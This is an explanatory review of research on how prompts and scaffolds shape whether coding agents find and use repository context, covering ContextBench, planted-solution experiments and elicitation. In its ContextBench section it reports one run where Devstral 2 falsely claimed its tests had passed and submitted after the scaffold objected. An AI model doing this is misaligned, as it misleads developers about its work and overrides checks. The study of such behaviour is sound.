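# How prompts and scaffolding change what coding agents notice and use in a codebase

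## What is context beyond the task, and what does it mean to elicit its use?

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that works on a software repository by calling tools in a loop to search, read and edit files and run commands. A developer usually gives the agent a narrow task, like fixing one bug. Context beyond the task is information in the repository that is relevant to the work but that the task statement neither gives nor points to, such as helper functions, project rules, notes and other bugs. Whether an agent uses this context depends partly on the model and partly on the prompts and software around the model, and a test score alone does not separate their effects.

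### How a coding agent works

The model itself only turns text into more text. The scaffold is the software that supplies the model's prompts and tools, runs the loop and manages the record of past steps. Many developers call the scaffold a "harness", and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses that word for the layer that provides the tools and manages the model's input.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the scaffold in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, assembles a prompt before the model produces anything. The prompt contains standing instructions from the product's developer (the system prompt), a list of tools with their descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any instructions the user has stored, and the name of the working directory. The task statement comes last. The user typically writes only a small part of the prompt. In the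 sample session of Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the system prompt alone takes up 4,200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the user never sees it.

The model then returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a shell command. If it returns a tool call, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message. The agent's trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and outputs in one run. Claude Code saves it to a plain text file, so a researcher can see what the model had received at each step.

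In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md. The prompt contains the file's name but not its text, which arrives only after the model requests `cat README.md`, the shell command that prints the file. More generally, the agent does not read project files automatically, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI, how does it work?*, which describes an early version of the program. The statement in Anthropic's documentation that Claude "sees your whole project" is true of what Claude Code can open, but not of what the model has in its context at a given step.

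Scaffolds load some files automatically. According to Anthropic, what is already loaded when a Claude Code session starts includes a CLAUDE.md file (or AGENTS.md instead), saved memory notes, tool names and short descriptions of optional skills. CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md are context files, which people write for agents and the scaffold gives to the model. Anthropic's list does not include CONTRIBUTING.md, where many projects keep their rules for human contributors. An agent learns those rules if it opens the file or if a context file repeats them.

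All of this has to fit into the context window, the text that the model can take into account at a given step. Every model has a maximum window size, which is up to 1 million tokens for recent Claude models. Long runs can still fill the window, and the scaffold then replaces the conversation with a summary. Afterwards, Claude Code re-reads at most the five most recently modified files, and it restores only the path of any file above 5,000 tokens. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. A line of code that the model received at step 10 may also be gone by step 90, when the model needs it.

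### Four kinds of context around one bug

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an agent to fix date parsing in an invoice importer, which reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March when the supplier meant 3 April. The request contains nothing else. Another module in the repository already has a tested date parser that handles both day-first and month-first dates. CONTRIBUTING.md requires a changelog entry for every fix. The function next to the broken one writes customers' card numbers to a log. A scratch folder holds a colleague's half-finished patch for the same date bug.

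| Kind of context | In the invoice repository | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| Code the fix needs | The importer itself; the tested date parser in another module | Use it |
| Project rules | The changelog entry that CONTRIBUTING.md requires | Obey them |
| Unexpected help | The colleague's half-finished patch | Consider it |
| Problems outside the task | Card numbers in the log | Report them |

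The responses differ because the consequences of a mistake differ. An agent could write a second date parser from scratch and pass every test, but the project would then have two parsers to maintain, which a pass/fail score does not measure. The agent must follow the changelog rule whether or not changelogs are useful. The patch may be out of date or wrong, or it may be an answer that a benchmark's creators forgot to delete. Reading the patch and discarding it may be the best choice, so counting how often agents copy it would be a poor measure of how well they use help.

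In the card number example, the agent should leave the logging function alone but mention it in one sentence of its final message, so the developer can decide what to do. Rewriting the function unasked would add a change to sensitive code to what the reviewer expects to be a three-line date fix, and some other program may depend on that log. A smaller flaw, such as a clumsy variable name two functions away, is probably not worth mentioning.

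The items also differ in how easily they reach the context window. The card logging is next to the bug, so an agent that opens the whole importer file will get it in context without looking for it. To find the parser, the agent has to search for it or guess the file name correctly. A directory listing would show that CONTRIBUTING.md exists, but not the rules in it.

### From surfaced to used

Information is surfaced once it appears in the agent's context window, whether or not the agent uses it. The model then has to recognise the information as relevant, use it, and in some cases report it to the developer. A trajectory shows whether the parser's file surfaced. It also shows almost conclusively whether the agent used the parser, because the finished code either calls it or does not.

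Recognition is harder to establish. If the agent writes "there is already a parser for this", that is good evidence of recognition. If it doesn't mention the parser, that is only weak evidence against recognition, since the model may have considered the parser and rejected it without saying so. In the Codex records that Bolin prints, the model's reasoning appears as a short summary next to an encrypted block, so even a complete trajectory can leave this stage partly hidden.

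An agent cannot use what never surfaced, and from this follows a simple identity:

P(used) = P(surfaced) × P(used | surfaced)

The last term is the probability of use in runs where the information surfaced. The identity assumes that "used" means "taken from the context window". A model that memorised a public repository during training might call the right helper without opening its file, so a researcher would have to count such runs separately.

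Suppose an agent gets the invoice task 100 times. It opens the parser's file in 60 runs and calls the parser in 30 of them, so P(used) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A different agent opens the file in all 100 runs and also calls the parser in 30, so P(used) = 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.3. The agents use the parser equally often but fail for different reasons. A better search tool might help the first agent, which missed the file 40 times, but not the second, which opened it every time. Failures like the second agent's do occur. In guidelines based on its experience of testing models, METR, which evaluates AI systems, lists trouble using information from earlier in the context.

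Pasting the parser's file into every prompt would lift the 60/30 agent to 50 uses in 100 only if the 40 runs that missed the file would use it as often as the 60 that found it. Quite possibly they would not. A run that went looking for a date parser was already inclined to reuse one, while a run that never looked might ignore the file even when the scaffold supplies it. P(used | surfaced) was measured only on runs that found the file themselves, so measuring the effect of forced surfacing requires new runs in which the scaffold always supplies the file.

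For the card numbers the same arithmetic works with "reported" in place of "used".

Here, we judge whether an agent "attended to" the parser by its observable behaviour: whether it opened the file, mentioned it, called the function, or changed its plan. Attention also has a technical sense. Attention weights are numbers inside the model that govern how strongly the processing of one token draws on other tokens. A passage can receive sizeable weights without any visible effect on the agent's work, and trajectories do not record the weights.

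### Capability, propensity and elicitation

If the agent never writes the changelog entry, it may be unable to, or it might have written a good one had the prompt mentioned project rules. A capability is what a model can do under some suitable conditions, and a propensity is what it tends to do under given conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is demonstrating it successfully.

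None of these terms is quite settled. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the field has no agreed definition of "capability", and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* acknowledges having no precise way to separate capabilities from propensities.

The most exact attempt comes from Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They start from a standard model in psychological testing, where the chance of success on an item is

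P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b the difficulty of the item, and a how sharply success rises around that difficulty. More ability never hurts. For propensities they multiply two such curves:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of a tendency, and success is likely only while θ is between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. The constant A scales the peak of the curve to 1. If b_u goes to infinity, so that a stronger tendency never makes success less likely, the formula reduces to the one for ability.

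Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this on six families of language models, using multiple-choice questions about colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. None of the tests involved coding agents, but the model fits the invoice case well. Let θ be an agent's readiness to go beyond the literal request. An agent whose θ is too low leaves out the changelog entry and doesn't mention the card numbers, while one whose θ is too high rewrites the logging function. The acceptable range also depends on the request, since "fix date parsing" leaves less room for extra changes than "clean up this module".

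Propensities also change with the prompt. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which builds on this model, uses system prompts to move an AI model up and down a scale from −3 to +3. A tendency measured under one system prompt therefore may not hold under another.

Elicitation means changing prompts, tools, scaffold or training so that a model shows what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line, and generating several answers to pick the best. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given test set-up and the score it could reach with better elicitation.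 METR (2024) made an early attempt to estimate this gap for agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

In the invoice case, suppose adding the sentence "look for existing helpers before writing new code" raises use of the parser from 30 runs in 100 to 75 in 100. The gap is then at least about 45 points. We can't give an upper limit because nobody knows what the best possible prompt would achieve.

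Some prompts raise the score by changing the task. Adding "Call the parser in the dates module" would probably bring use of the parser close to 100, but it would also make the parser part of the task statement, so the test would no longer measure whether the agent finds and uses context beyond the task. Anwar and colleagues describe a deeper version of this problem. A model that can add may multiply correctly once the prompt spells out how to multiply by repeated addition, and it is then unclear whether the model could already multiply or learned how from the prompt.

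Failures are also hard to interpret because, as Anwar and colleagues point out, a low benchmark score looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or failed to grasp or adopt what people wanted from it. Better prompting can reveal an ability but can't prove that the model lacks one. METR's guidelines sort failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. If the scaffold accidentally cuts off part of the task instructions, the failure is "spurious" and the evaluator should repair it. If the model struggles to use information from earlier in its context, METR counts the failure as "real" because it has no obvious fix. In the first case, the missing instructions never surfaced, while in the second, the information surfaced but went unused. METR describes these categories as reasoned guesses that it had not tested, and sorting failures this way is not enough to tell a missing ability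 from an unelicited one.

The choice of statistic also matters. If the agent writes the changelog entry in 3 runs out of 100, its propensity to do so is low, and that 3% rate is what matters to a developer who runs the agent once. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a better measure of what the model is able to do, because an agent is unlikely to write a correct changelog entry by accident. For k = 50, pass@k is about 78% if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.97^50).

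The EU's AI Code of Practice asks developers to examine their models' propensities as well as their capabilities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code also requires elicitation good enough to minimise underestimates of capability. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that this elicitation must match both what potential misusers could achieve and the model's expected use. These can require different set-ups, with an elaborate scaffold for the misuser and the ordinary product for everyday use.

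Researchers should therefore report a result with the set-up that produced it. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim is about one test configuration if it leaves out how the capability was elicited. In their audit of published evaluations, only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, disclosed whether the researchers had switched that reasoning on.

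## Do agents find the code they need, and do they use what they find?

*ContextBench* (2026) tries to distinguish cases where an agent never finds the code needed for a fix from cases where it finds the code but doesn't use it, which a pass/fail score can't do. It records which code an agent opens and compares it with the code that experienced developers judged necessary. It covers 1,136 issues from 66 repositories in eight programming languages.

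### How developers marked the needed code

ContextBench takes its issues from four older benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues from Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. After removing duplicates, it favoured issues that few published agents had solved, or whose accepted fix touched many files or scattered parts of the codebase. Its scores therefore reflect how agents perform on issues that are harder than everyday ones.

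For each issue, a developer traced what the accepted patch depends on, such as the functions it calls, the classes it inherits from and the data that flows through it, and kept only the code that the fix strictly required. ContextBench calls this code the gold context. It averages roughly 460 lines in four files and took about 40 minutes per issue to mark.

The team then gave GPT-5 only the gold context, without the repository, and let it attempt five patches. If at least one passed the tests, the context counted as sufficient and a second developer trimmed it. If none passed, two more developers marked the context for that issue from scratch, and the three reconciled their versions. Some gold contexts may therefore never have led to a working patch, because an issue can be too hard for the model even when it has the right code.

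### Recall, precision and F1

ContextBench logs the code that the agent opens during a run. Before submitting its patch, the agent must also list the files and line ranges it relied on. The main scores compare this declared list with the gold context:

Recall = |declared ∩ gold| / |gold|

Precision = |declared ∩ gold| / |declared|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall falls when the list omits needed code, and precision falls when it includes code that isn't needed. F1 is high only if both are high. ContextBench calculates each score over files, lines, and blocks (definitions such as functions and classes).

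Suppose the gold context in the invoice repository is a 30-line function in the importer and the 20-line date parser in another module. The agent declares 100 lines of the importer, which contain four functions, only one of which is in the gold context.

| Level | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Block | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Line | 30/50 = 0.60 | 30/100 = 0.30 | 0.40 |

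Another measure, the drop, is the share of gold code that the agent opened but left out of its declaration. If the agent had also opened the date parser, it would have seen all 50 gold lines but declared only 30, a drop of 0.4. Irrelevant code that the agent opened and discarded doesn't count towards the drop.

### Five scaffolds with one model

ContextBench ran five scaffolds on a subset of 500 issues, all with GPT-5. The simple baseline, mini-SWE-agent, has the model search and read code with basic shell commands. SWE-agent and OpenHands add tools for moving around in files. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps and picks files by semantic search, while Prometheus searches a graph of the repository.

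| Scaffold | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Line F1 | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 0.312 | 0.472 |
| Agentless | 0.609 | 0.352 | 0.461 | 0.318 | 0.376 | 0.452 |
| SWE-agent | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.476 | 0.228 | 0.208 | 0.490 |
| OpenHands | 0.733 | 0.400 | 0.472 | 0.203 | 0.130 | 0.490 |
| Prometheus | 0.717 | 0.336 | 0.584 | 0.195 | 0.231 | 0.512 |

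*ContextBench* concludes that elaborate scaffolds improve retrieval only marginally. The F1 scores in its table mostly support this, since the baseline beats all four others at file level and all but Agentless at line level. Agentless's line-level score of 0.376 was probably calculated differently from the rest. It equals the F1 of Agentless's average recall and average precision, whereas the other four scores are well below the F1 of their own averages, as one would expect if F1 was calculated for each issue and then averaged.

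The order changes when the scaffolds are ranked by issues solved. Prometheus solves the most, 51.2% against 47.2% for the baseline, despite a lower line-level F1. This four-point gap is 20 issues out of 500, and chance alone could produce a gap of about six points between two independent samples of this size. The experiment therefore doesn't establish either that Prometheus is better or that elaborate scaffolds are useless.

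File recall matches the solve rates better than F1 does. The three scaffolds with file recall above 0.7 also solve the most issues. This makes sense if missing a file can prevent a fix while a few hundred surplus lines do little harm, although five scaffolds are too few to be sure. On SWE-bench Verified alone, ContextBench's *Leaderboard* also shows Prometheus with high file coverage (0.799) and low file precision (0.346).

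The precision scores also depend on how the prompt worded the request for the declaration. In mini-SWE-agent, the agent was told to declare only the sections it had examined "to create your patch". In SWE-agent, it was told to declare source files it had "viewed or edited", so a model that followed the instruction would list more and score lower on precision after the same search. In OpenHands, the agent also had to announce each line range before reading it, which may have changed what it chose to read.

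### Four models with one scaffold

ContextBench also compared four models in mini-SWE-agent, all released in 2025.

| Model | File recall | Line recall | Line precision | Line F1 | Drop | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 0.312 | 0.179 | 0.472 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.720 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 0.344 | 0.196 | 0.530 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.587 | 0.313 | 0.529 | 0.311 | 0.431 | 0.364 |
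| Devstral 2 | 0.660 | 0.404 | 0.485 | 0.332 | 0.435 | 0.402 |

The models read code very differently. GPT-5 made about 6 reading steps per issue, at 119 lines each, while Devstral 2 made 22 steps at 12 lines each. On average, 71% of the code in a Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading step had appeared earlier in the run.

At line level, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have higher recall than precision, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 have higher precision than recall. *ContextBench* nevertheless states that all the models favour recall. F1 combines precision and recall, so it doesn't show which is higher. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost identical line-level F1 scores, yet GPT-5 solves 47% of the issues and Gemini 36%. Again, the models rank in the same order by file recall as by solve rate.

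A model's recall is roughly the share of gold code it opened times the share of that code it kept, so the drop figures let us estimate the two separately. If those figures refer to lines, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Devstral 2 each opened 71% to 74% of the gold lines, and Gemini 2.5 Pro opened about 55%. On this estimate, Devstral 2 opened nearly as much gold code as GPT-5 but kept far less of it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro opened less and kept less.

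*ContextBench* interprets the drop as evidence that agents fail to retain or use what they find. However, the "used" code is whatever the agent declares. A model that lists only the lines it edited will have high precision and a high drop even if everything else it read shaped the patch, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 have that combination. Devstral 2's trajectories are also doubtful because in one run it wrote 107 actions in a single reply, claimed that the tests had passed, and submitted its patch after the scaffold objected. *ContextBench* suggests that the model may have seen benchmark material in training.

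Reading individual trajectories gives firmer evidence of where an agent went wrong. *ContextBench* describes three failures:

- Agentless never retrieved the Django file that produces the error in the issue. It picked files whose names resembled words in the report and edited the wrong part of the framework.
- Prometheus read two methods of a dictionary class in the Requests library but not its constructor. It then passed the constructor the wrong kind of object, and 26 tests failed.
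- OpenHands reproduced a time zone bug in SQLite but fixed it only for MySQL, although a directory listing had shown it the SQLite and Oracle folders. It had also opened a class with a ready-made time zone property, and wrote its own lookup instead.

The unused time zone property is a real instance of the invoice repository's date parser: the code surfaced and the agent didn't use it.

The gold context has limits too, because it comes from one accepted patch and another good fix might need different code. To check this, ContextBench traced a gold context for each patch in 82 issues with alternative patches that also pass the tests. The average Jaccard similarity, which is the size of two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union, was 0.95. This suggests that small variations in a patch change the gold context little, but the patches were semantically equivalent, so the check doesn't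 cover a different kind of fix that relies on other parts of the codebase. The gold context also leaves out project rules and neighbouring bugs. ContextBench therefore measures how agents handle only one of the four kinds of context in the invoice repository, the code the fix needs.

### Newer models still miss files

*Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tested newer OpenAI models on 287 cases from real projects. In each case, the agent had to find the tests that belong to a code change, the extra files needed to answer a review comment, or the source file behind a test failure. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 touched none of the relevant files in 27.2% of cases, and GPT-5.5 touched none in 29.3%. GPT-5.4-mini, in a different set-up, touched none in 35.2%. The agents didn't write patches, so the study can't show how often missing these files would have caused a fix to fail.

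An agent can find the right file and still miss the code it needs. Half of the relevant files in the benchmark had 515 lines or more, and the evidence inside them typically took up 27 lines. An agent that opens only the first 200 lines of such a file may not see that evidence.

Agents also seem to stop looking too early. In a pilot with 45 cases, Qin and Xie allowed GPT-5.5 up to 16 tool calls for searching and reading. It made 3.7 on average and reached a relevant file in 23 cases. When the prompt also contained randomly chosen irrelevant files from the repository, the agent made 8.5 calls on average and reached a relevant file in 33 cases. The random files may have given it clues about how the repository was organised, and each condition was run only once per case. Still, the agent could evidently find more than it did by default, so part of the original shortfall came from its tendency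 to search too little.

Popular benchmarks may not reveal this weakness, because many of their issues require little reading. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified issues it solved. They then rewrote the repositories to spread out the relevant information without changing how the programs behaved. They routed imports through chains of four files, renamed the file that needed fixing and put near-copies beside it, and moved constants into separate data files.

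Across eight models in mini-SWE-agent, agents opened an average of 13.2 files in the altered repositories, where the search was harder, up from 4.8 in the originals. The extra reading didn't make up for the difficulty, and the average solve rate fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.2% to 63.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 70.6% to 54.4%. The altered repositories are stranger than most real ones, so the size of the fall may differ in ordinary projects.

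Li and colleagues also turned the alterations into separate tasks, such as restoring a missing link in a chain of imports. GPT-5 succeeded at this in 11% of cases, and in 82% when the prompt explained how the repository had changed and which relations mattered. That prompt gave GPT-5 much of what it would otherwise have had to work out, so the improvement doesn't prove that it could have done the task unaided. A scaffold that didn't supply the missing information provides better evidence. It made the agent explore the repository and write its own summary, then use that summary to solve the task, and results improved for all four models tested.

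### Supplying the right files

If search were the main obstacle, telling an agent where to look should solve most issues. In *Loc2Repair*, Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) gave the agent a prompt that named the files modified by the accepted patch, but the agent could still look elsewhere. They ran three open models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, using a scaffold based on mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Solved without hints | Solved with the right files named |
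|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B-IT | 43.2% | 49.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 37.4% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 53.4% | 60.8% |
| Pooled | 44.7% | 52.4% |

The improvement is statistically significant for every model. It is the net result of 230 attempts going from unsolved to solved and 114 going the other way. Correct file names should rarely hurt, so many of those 114 losses probably reflect chance differences between runs. File names predicted by two small models also raised the pooled solve rate, to about 49%.

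Almost half of the attempts still failed when a hint named the right files. Not all of these failures show that the agent ignored what it read. The hint covered only the files that needed changes, so the agent might still have missed a helper or a constant elsewhere. An agent can also understand the relevant code and still write a bad patch.

Giving systems more exact code locations doesn't remove the problem either. In *Beyond Localization*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the correct files and line ranges to three repair systems, which build a limited prompt from retrieved code before generating patches. The correct locations helped all three, but each still solved fewer than half of the 300 test issues. *BLAgent* (2026) shows a similar gap with predicted locations. With GPT-OSS as the model, its first-choice file was correct nearly 80% of the time, but the repair system given its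 predictions solved only about 38% of issues.

Good directions can also reduce how much agents have to search. *SHERLOC* (2026) gave predicted locations and diagnostic findings to SWE-agent and OpenHands, each running with five different models. Agents used fewer tokens to locate the bug in all ten agent-model combinations, and the solve rate stayed the same or improved in eight.

### Irrelevant and outdated code

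Supplying more code also lengthens the prompt, which could itself change the result. Zhao and colleagues controlled for this in two of their repair systems. In some runs they added useful evidence to the prompt, and in others they added an equal number of tokens of either meaningless filler or code evidence from a different issue in the same repository. Most of the useful additions beat both controls, so their benefit came from the content, not the length.

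Code related to a bug can still mislead a model. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes a bug in SymPy, a Python mathematics library. The fault was in one function that relied on shared polynomial code. Given a broad context, the model changed how the shared code raised errors and left the faulty function alone. In other cases, it redesigned the code around a bug that needed only a small local fix.

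This evidence does not show what happens late in a long run. The random files in Qin and Xie's pilot totaled about 2,400 tokens, a tiny part of a modern context window, and the repair systems in Zhao and colleagues' study use bounded prompts instead of accumulating a long history of tool calls.

Outdated code can also mislead models because it still looks relevant. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) took 17 functions from five Python projects whose parameters had changed, and showed models snippets from before the change. With these snippets, both Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and gpt-4.1-mini were more likely to write calls that no longer work. Without any retrieved code, the models still got most calls wrong, but they seldom wrote the outdated version. The sample is small, and these are small, older models completing code rather than agents that can run tests. Still, the models used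 code they should have rejected, which is the opposite of the mistake the drop is meant to measure.

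## Do agents act on useful information they did not expect?

An agent fixing the date bug in the invoice repository has a reason to search for a date parser, but no reason to expect a colleague's half-finished patch in a scratch folder. The drop that ContextBench found between the code agents opened and the code they declared covers only code that the fix needs. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested a very obvious form of unexpected help by putting complete solutions into the agents' working environments and recording whether the agents opened them. The agents often saw that a solution existed and carried on without it. Engländer and colleagues conclude that current agents lack "environmental curiosity", the capability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. Another possible explanation is that agents leave a file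 named `solution.sh` alone because using it looks like cheating.

### Planted solutions

Engländer and colleagues applied a method they call solution injection to SWE-Bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and AppWorld. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks such as system administration and data processing. In AppWorld, an agent does everyday chores, such as managing emails, through the commands of simulated apps. For SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the researchers placed an executable file, `solution.sh`, in the agent's working directory. For AppWorld, they added a command, `cli solution`, and documentation stating that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

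A directory listing shows only the file's name, and the AppWorld help text shows only a description of the command. The agent has to open the file or call the command to see the answer.

The main experiments used three open models from 2025: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort, GLM-4.7, and Cohere's Command A Reasoning, which the team fine-tuned on agent tasks. Unless noted otherwise, the models had ten attempts per task and ran in Terminus, a scaffold whose only tool here was a bash shell.

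A run counts as a discovery if a command brings the file name or the help text into the agent's context. It counts as an interaction if any of the agent's commands refers to the solution, for example by containing "solution.sh" or "cli solution". The interaction rule is crude, since it would count an agent that deletes the file and might miss one that prints every file in the folder at once.

### discovery@k and interaction@k

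If an event occurred in c of n attempts at a task, the estimated probability that it occurs at least once in k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all lack the event. Averaging over tasks gives discovery@k if the event is a discovery and interaction@k if it is an interaction. The same formula is the usual estimator for pass@k.

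If an agent opens the planted file in 2 of 10 attempts, C(8, 3) = 56 of the C(10, 3) = 120 possible sets of three attempts contain no interaction, so interaction@3 = 1 − 56/120 = 0.533. Treating the observed rate of 0.2 as the true rate would give 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, but this method underestimates interaction@3 on average. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the ordinary rate per run. For k = 10, it equals 1 for a task if the agent opened the file at least once and 0 otherwise, so the average across tasks is the share of tasks with at least one interaction.

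### How often agents opened the solutions

The table gives percentages of runs. The "given discovery" column divides interaction@1 by discovery@1, and Command A is the version fine-tuned on terminal tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | discovery@1 | interaction@1 | Interaction given discovery | Solved without / with planted solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 45.7 | 44.5 / 55.9 |
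| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 63.5 | 44.6 / 62.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7 | 50.3 | 63.1 | 28.0 / 45.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 17.7 | 45.9 / 46.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 11.0 | 63.1 / 63.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Command A | 93.9 | 14.8 | 15.8 | not reported / 42.2 |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.5 / 43.1 |
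| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 63.3 / 62.3 |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 34.7 / 34.5 |

The gap is widest on AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b saw the documentation in 97.54% of runs and called the solution in 0.53%. The discovery rate is high because the AppWorld prompt requires the agent to run `cli --help` before anything else.

Engländer and colleagues write that agents ignore discovered solutions in most trials, even under the best settings they tried. This holds for every model on SWE-Bench Verified and AppWorld, and for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench. But four of the eight models and reasoning settings tested on Terminal-Bench, including GLM-4.7 and Command A, interacted with a discovered solution more often than not. Command A did so in about 63% of the runs in which it saw the solution file, and in 50.3% of all runs. The versions of Command A fine-tuned on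 AppWorld tasks and on software issues also exceeded 60%.

An agent can also interact with a planted file without using what it contains. If every gpt-oss-120b run that interacted with the file on SWE-Bench Verified had succeeded, and the other runs had succeeded at the same rate as without the file, the model would have solved about 55% of issues. It solved 46.9%, one point more than without the file. Either many of the interacting runs didn't apply the file's contents, or most of them would have succeeded anyway. On AppWorld, the same model's score rose by 2.6 points although it almost never called the solution, so differences of two or three points in these experiments may be chance.

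Part of the difference between benchmarks may come from the prompts. The Terminal-Bench prompt instructs the agent to investigate every file it discovers, while the SWE-Bench prompt suggests reading code relevant to the issue and asks for minimal changes. Removing the exploration instructions from the Terminal-Bench prompt lowered gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate from 37.1% to 23.1%, much closer to its 17.4% on SWE-Bench Verified.

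Over ten attempts, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution at least once on 82.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks and 67.4% of SWE-Bench issues, but on only 5.3% of AppWorld tasks. On the first two benchmarks, its low rate per run therefore seems to reflect a weak tendency to investigate the file more than an inability to do so.

### An extra editing tool

Many scaffolds give agents a dedicated tool for editing files. Engländer and colleagues added one, `str_replace_editor`, to two scaffolds and tested them on SWE-Bench Verified. The agents solved more issues but interacted with fewer of the solutions they discovered. The Command A model here is the version fine-tuned on software issues.

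| Model and scaffold | Solved: bash only / with editor | Interaction given discovery: bash only / with editor |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 46.9% / 50.9% | 17.7% / 11.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 12.0% / 48.6% | 18.1% / 8.5% |
| Command A, Terminus | 42.7% / 44.6% | 23.1% / 20.1% |
| Command A, SWE-agent | 25.2% / 35.2% | 11.8% / 6.1% |

Restricting agents to bash increased interaction in all four comparisons, but by different amounts. Engländer and colleagues state that the restriction roughly doubles interaction. This is true in SWE-agent, but in Terminus the increase was about 50% for gpt-oss-120b and about 15% for Command A.

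They conjecture that an agent with an editor starts editing right away, whereas an agent with only a shell has to examine its surroundings first. In the runs where agents interacted with the solution, they did so at about the same point (a median of step 18 with the editor and step 15 without), so the editor seems to prevent interaction rather than delay it. Command A had not seen this editor during the team's fine-tuning, which suggests that the habit of editing right away comes from earlier training.

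The SWE-agent comparison is weaker evidence than the Terminus results. In SWE-agent, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.8% of the original issues with the editor but only 5.8% without it, and an agent that can hardly edit files may look around more because it is stuck. In Terminus, the agent worked reasonably well either way.

The editor is still an improvement for developers because agents solved more issues with it, despite a lower interaction rate. The rate of opening unexpected files therefore can't serve as a general measure of a good scaffold.

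### Reasoning effort and prompts

On Terminal-Bench, higher reasoning effort made gpt-oss-120b more likely to discover the solution and more likely to interact with it once discovered. It discovered the solution in 63.0% of runs at low effort, 76.0% at medium and 81.2% at high. Among the runs where it discovered the solution, it interacted with it in 17.65%, 36.68% and 45.69%, respectively. On SWE-Bench Verified, its interaction rate over all runs rose from 0.8% at low effort to 17.4% at high. On AppWorld, that rate was zero at low and medium effort and 0.5% at high.

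Engländer and colleagues also compared five prompts for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench. One was a base prompt explaining how to operate the terminal, and the other four added instructions to that base prompt.

| Added instruction | Characteristic wording | interaction@1 | Solved, original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.1% | 40.0% |
| Exploration | "you must understand the environment that you are in" | 29.3% | 41.4% |
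| Exploration and curiosity | "Be curious." | 30.1% | 42.4% |
| Exploration and reflection | "pause to reflect on the outcome before proceeding" | 30.6% | 42.9% |
| Exploration and investigation | "you must investigate every file you discovered" | 37.1% | 44.5% |

The last prompt adds an instruction not to start the main task before examining the available resources, and it is the default in all other Terminal-Bench experiments. Telling the model to be curious added less than one point to plain exploration, while this concrete instruction added about eight.

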